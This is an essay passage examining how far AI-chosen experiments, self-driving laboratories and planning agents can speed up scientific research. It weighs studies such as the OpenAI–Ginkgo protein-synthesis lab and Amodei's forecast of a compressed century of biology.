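He claims only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, not that it would prefer general relativity to Newton's theory. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim, because a reasoner can consider a theory without any evidence for it. His ideal reasoner also needs unlimited computing power, since it compares every hypothesis that a computer could express.

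The physicists Robert Pound and Glen Rebka tested one of Einstein's predictions about gravity in 1959 and 1960 inside a single tower at Harvard. They sent gamma rays over a height of 22.5 metres and measured a change in frequency of about two parts in a thousand trillion. The experiment needed little data, but it did need a radioactive source, a very sensitive detector and a prediction of the effect to look for. It fits a modest version of Yudkowsky's view, in which a great reasoner runs a few excellent experiments instead of none. Even the people in his story later read the aliens' physics papers, so they depend on experiments that the aliens ran.

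### Letting an algorithm choose

Bayesian optimisation is the most common way to automate the choice of experiments. Suppose chemists want to know which temperature, time and concentration give the highest yield. A statistical model starts from a few results and assumes that similar recipes give similar yields. For each untried recipe it produces a best guess and a margin of error, which is wide where nobody has tested anything similar. A simple rule then picks the recipe with the highest value of

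best guess + k × margin of error,

where a larger k makes the search more adventurous. With k = 1, the rule would try a recipe with a predicted yield of 60%, give or take 20, before one with 70%, give or take 5. The chemists run the experiment, the model takes in the result, and the cycle repeats. The broader term active learning covers any method in which a model chooses the data it will learn from next.

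*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of materials and chemistry to find out how many experiments this saves. It divided the number of experiments an ordinary method needed to reach a given result by the number the algorithm needed. The 33 ratios ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The saving tended to be larger when researchers had more things to vary at once.

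The ordinary method was usually random choice, which is a weak baseline. Someone choosing at random needs 69 tries for an even chance of hitting one of the best 1% of recipes, so a sixfold saving would reduce that to about 12. But an experienced chemist wouldn't choose at random, and only two of the 33 comparisons involved human choices. In one of those, experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, while the algorithm took ten.

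Adesiji and colleagues also describe a larger contest between an optimiser and 50 expert chemists to raise the yield of a reaction. After five experiments the chemists' yields were 15% higher on average, because they knew where to start. The optimiser had overtaken them by the fifteenth experiment, and within 50 experiments it found the best recipe, which none of the chemists did. An AI that combined the chemists' knowledge with the optimiser's ability to keep improving might beat both, and developers hope to build roughly that with language models.

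Only seven of the 33 comparisons were between two sets of new physical experiments. In 19, the algorithm chose from a table or model of experiments already done, and in the other seven it worked on a computer simulation. Researchers whose algorithm saved nothing may also have been less likely to publish. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noise greatly increased the number of experiments needed when the best recipes occupied a small, sharply defined region. That is a bad sign for biology, where results are noisy and a small change to a molecule can make it useless.

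### Planning research on computers

Language-model agents can plan whole studies as well as single recipes. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, tested a planner for research that runs on computers, such as training small models. It keeps a branching tree of research plans. At each step, it either tests a plan or writes new versions of one it has already tested, and the chance of following a branch is proportional to

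Q^α, with α = 1/r up to a maximum of 10,

where Q is the branch's average score so far and r is the share of the budget left. Take two branches that have scored 0.6 and 0.5. With the whole budget left, the planner would follow the better one 55% of the time. With a tenth left, it would do so 86% of the time, because there is little opportunity to use anything it learned from the other.

On 12 AI research tasks, the planner averaged 13.3 complete attempts, compared with 27 for a simpler agent that kept revising its current version. The planner's average score was about 10% higher. These figures come from one run per task, and one task accounts for much of the score difference. When Yu and colleagues ran six programming tasks three times each with a smaller model, the planner matched the simpler agent's scores with 24% fewer attempts.

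The budget limited how much text the agents could read and write, not their time or computing power. The planner used part of it on planning, so it had less left for attempts. That is worthwhile if an attempt takes a month in a laboratory, but not if it takes a minute. The agents also had to rediscover known findings in the 12 research tasks, so these results are only weak evidence that the planner would save as many attempts on a new question.

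### OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein factory

In a closed-loop laboratory, which many researchers call a self-driving laboratory, an AI chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* announced one that the company had set up with Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs robotic biology laboratories. OpenAI argued that the bottleneck in much of life science is iteration, which such laboratories could speed up.

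Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and mix the contents with DNA that specifies the protein and with many salts, sugars and other ingredients. GPT-5's task was to find a recipe that made a fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible. It designed the first round of recipes using only general knowledge. Software rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots mixed the rest on plastic plates, each holding four copies of each of 78 recipes plus some controls. They usually waited about 20 hours, then measured how brightly the mixtures glowed. GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round.

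Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report testing 29,527 different recipes in six rounds over six months. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe. It also yielded about 3.0 grams per litre, up from 2.4.

People made important changes between rounds. After GPT-5 noted that copies of the same recipe gave very different results, Ginkgo's staff altered the stock solutions to make the robots more accurate. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. Before the fourth round, they improved the bacterial extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Costs then fell sharply, but nobody can say which change mattered most because so many were made together.

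The cost figures have the same problem. The higher yield alone would have cut the cost to about $551 a gram. The rest of the saving came from a cheaper mixture, with roughly four-fifths of that in the extract and DNA. The laboratory's standard procedure fixed the amounts of both, so GPT-5 didn't choose them. It did find recipes that yielded more protein with less of the two most expensive ingredients, which is still useful. But these recipes may not suit other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best on 12 others, it made only six in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory test.

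The experiment is stronger evidence that robots can run many tests than that GPT-5 needs only a few. Smith and colleagues don't report what a team of biologists or an ordinary optimiser would have achieved with the same robots and the same 29,527 recipes. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much GPT-5's choices saved.

### Smaller campaigns

Other groups have tried to learn more from fewer experiments. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents run 18 experiments on growing thin films of a battery material. The agents wrote down hypotheses and tested conditions they expected to fail as well as ones they expected to succeed. Testing expected failures is informative because testing only expected successes makes it hard to tell whether the hypothesis is right or whether every condition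 would succeed. The agents found that good films form only at about 650–690 °C, with an abrupt threshold. That is impressive for 18 experiments, but the finding concerned one main variable, so trying 18 evenly spaced temperatures might have worked nearly as well.

An AI also has to know whether its instruments measure the right thing. *Reasoning in the loop* (Stanton, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Anthropic and BigHat Biosciences on two antibody-like proteins. Over seven rounds, scientists and Claude designed about 1,010 variants, grouped so that each comparison would show what a particular mutation did. By looking at the raw curves instead of the summary numbers, they found that in each project one measure of how the protein responds to heat didn't measure what its name implied. An optimiser would have kept improving that number. Stanton and colleagues point out that neither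 more data nor a better model can fix a poor measure, and that spotting the problem usually takes an expert.

Automation has already saved chemists a lot of labour. *Materials Informatics* (2026) reports that the RoboChem system can work out in a week how best to make 10 to 20 molecules, which would take a student several months. But each new kind of experiment tends to need new equipment. Berkeley's A-Lab, whose claims about new materials led to a correction, worked in ordinary air, so researchers built a separate version inside sealed chambers to make compounds that air would spoil. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes the sealed version and notes that AI can propose materials far faster than laboratories can test them.

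The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that AI systems can complete parts of the research cycle with a particular set of equipment, but that nobody has demonstrated a general AI scientist that works unattended. It also cites a 2025 study in which models that answered questions about a field well weren't reliably competent in the laboratory.

### Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences

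Two well-funded companies want to use automated laboratories to produce new training data as well as discoveries. One is Periodic Labs, which launched in 2025 and whose founders include a leader of DeepMind's GNoME crystal search. One of its goals is to discover new superconductors. According to its launch statement, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), its laboratories will supply gigabytes of data per experiment, including the failures that papers leave out. Collecting such data is a sensible answer to the shortage of records that Reed describes, but the statement describes only plans.

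Lila Sciences makes a similar case. *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence* (Beam, January 2026), by its chief technology officer, argues that AI has largely used up the internet's text and that experiments should be the next source of data. Its chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, told Brodsky in *The scientific sprint* that Lila had taken four months to find new catalysts for making hydrogen that contain no platinum-group metals. Experts had supposedly expected this to take a decade.

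A founder gave that account in an interview. Some hydrogen plants have long used nickel instead of platinum, so outsiders can't judge the claim without knowing how active and durable Lila's catalysts are. In an undated profile, Excedr, which leases laboratory equipment, said Lila had not yet published peer-reviewed data supporting its claims, though that may have changed. For now, the results from Ginkgo, which include recipes and costs, are much stronger evidence about closed-loop laboratories than either company's announcements.

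### How much time this saves

Faster thinking speeds up a project only to the extent that thinking was what took the time. Let f be the share of the project that experiments take. If thinking becomes a times faster and experiments take b times less time, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f)/a + f/b).

A ten-month project with two months of thinking and eight of experiments has f = 0.8. In the table, the experiments are assumed to run one after another, so halving their number halves the time they take.

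| Change | Months left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Instant thinking | 8 | 1.25 times |
| Instant thinking, 1.3 times fewer experiments | 6.2 | 1.6 times |
| Instant thinking, 6 times fewer experiments | 1.3 | 7.5 times |
| The same, but 5 of the 8 months are unavoidable waiting | 5.5 | 1.8 times |

The sixfold figure is the median from Adesiji and colleagues, mostly from comparisons with weak methods such as random choice. The 1.3 figure comes from the comparison with experts in the temperature task. The figure for a future AI could be higher than either. But the bottom row most resembles medicine, where choosing better experiments doesn't make patients' diseases progress faster.

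Running experiments side by side can save time even if it doesn't reduce their number. To find the right compound among a million, researchers could give each one a 20-digit label made of zeros and ones. They could then prepare 20 mixtures in advance, one for each digit, containing all the compounds with a one in that place. All 20 tests could run on the same day, and the results would give the right compound's label. This works because the researchers know all the candidates at the start. In most research, one result suggests the next hypothesis, so the number of rounds matters more than the number of tests. Ginkgo's robots tested thousands of recipes per round, but each round still took weeks, even though a reaction usually took less than a day.

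Some rounds take decades. In 1989, researchers in Wisconsin began to study whether eating less lengthens the lives of rhesus monkeys, and in 2009 they reported that it seemed to. A similar study at the US National Institute on Aging found no clear benefit in 2012, perhaps because the two groups had fed their monkeys differently. An AI might have spotted that difference in the plans and spared both teams confusion, but they would still have had to wait for the monkeys to age.

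Large instruments cause another kind of delay. European governments approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and physicists saw its first collisions in 2009 and used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012. AI could improve the design of the next collider and get more out of this one's data, but it can't easily run a thousand colliders in parallel.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei expects AI to overcome much of this. In a passage of his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that Brodsky quotes, he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, roughly a tenfold speed-up. If experiments take 80% of the time now, a tenfold speed-up would require them to take an eighth as long, even if thinking took no time.

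Amodei accepts that cells and animals grow at their own pace and that trials take time. But he thinks a few powerful discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that clever people could have made many of them years earlier. Biologists noticed the CRISPR repeats in the 1980s, for instance, but didn't turn them into a gene-editing tool until 2012. He also expects AI to invent better instruments and methods, which would make later experiments cheaper or more informative. An AI that found ten such tools would do more for biology than one that saved a few experiments on every project.

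He also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the arithmetic supports this. Detecting a cut in deaths from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 patients in each group, but detecting a cut from 10% to 1% would take only about 100. Doctors could also keep the larger groups and finish the trial early. If the deaths would otherwise occur steadily over five years, 3,200 untreated patients would have as many deaths in about two months as 100 would have in five years. So if a drug worked immediately, a trial could show that within a few months. Large groups aren't possible for a disease with only 400 known patients, and a short trial can't reveal side effects that take years to appear.

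The argument depends on AI finding such drugs before any trial has tested them, so AI would again have to learn from weak evidence. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), Marinka Zitnik, who leads a Harvard group that develops AI for medicine, and her colleagues are more cautious about this than Amodei. They contrast mathematics, where a computer can check huge numbers of candidates at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative". They say that laboratories have confirmed findings by AI scientists, but that evidence of AI revising its hypotheses in response to experiments is still often anecdotal. They imagine scientists choosing which experiments to pursue, while AI keeps track of what each result implies for each hypothesis.

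Zitnik and colleagues describe what has to improve, and Amodei predicts that a much more capable AI will improve it. They mainly differ over how much more informative intelligence can make tests, and the evidence from the 29,527 recipes and the 18 thin films can't settle that.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, objected on X that AI would instead provide "a country of yes-men on servers", whereas real breakthroughs come from people like Copernicus, who contradicted what everyone around him believed. But Copernicus had his idea long before anyone could confirm it. He published it in 1543, and Galileo's telescope didn't show phases of Venus that the old Earth-centered system couldn't explain until 1610. A more original AI might have thought to build a telescope, but it would still have needed one to confirm the idea.

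Ageing is the hardest case for Amodei, who suggested at Davos in January 2025 that AI might make it possible to double the human lifespan within five to ten years. A one-year trial with some 2,300 people in each group would probably detect a drug that halved the death rate of 70-year-olds, which is about 2% a year. However, the risk of death doubles roughly every eight years of adult life, so halving it adds only about eight years, and nobody could directly observe a doubled lifespan within a decade.

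In his essay, Amodei hopes for a reliable early measure of ageing, such as a blood test, so that researchers wouldn't have to wait for people to die. AI could look for one in blood that volunteers gave decades ago, since researchers already know how long many of them lived. But a test that predicts death in untreated people may mislead doctors about a drug, as irregular heartbeats did in the 1980s. Researchers would have to give people the drug and wait to find out whether it lengthens life as well as improving the test result.
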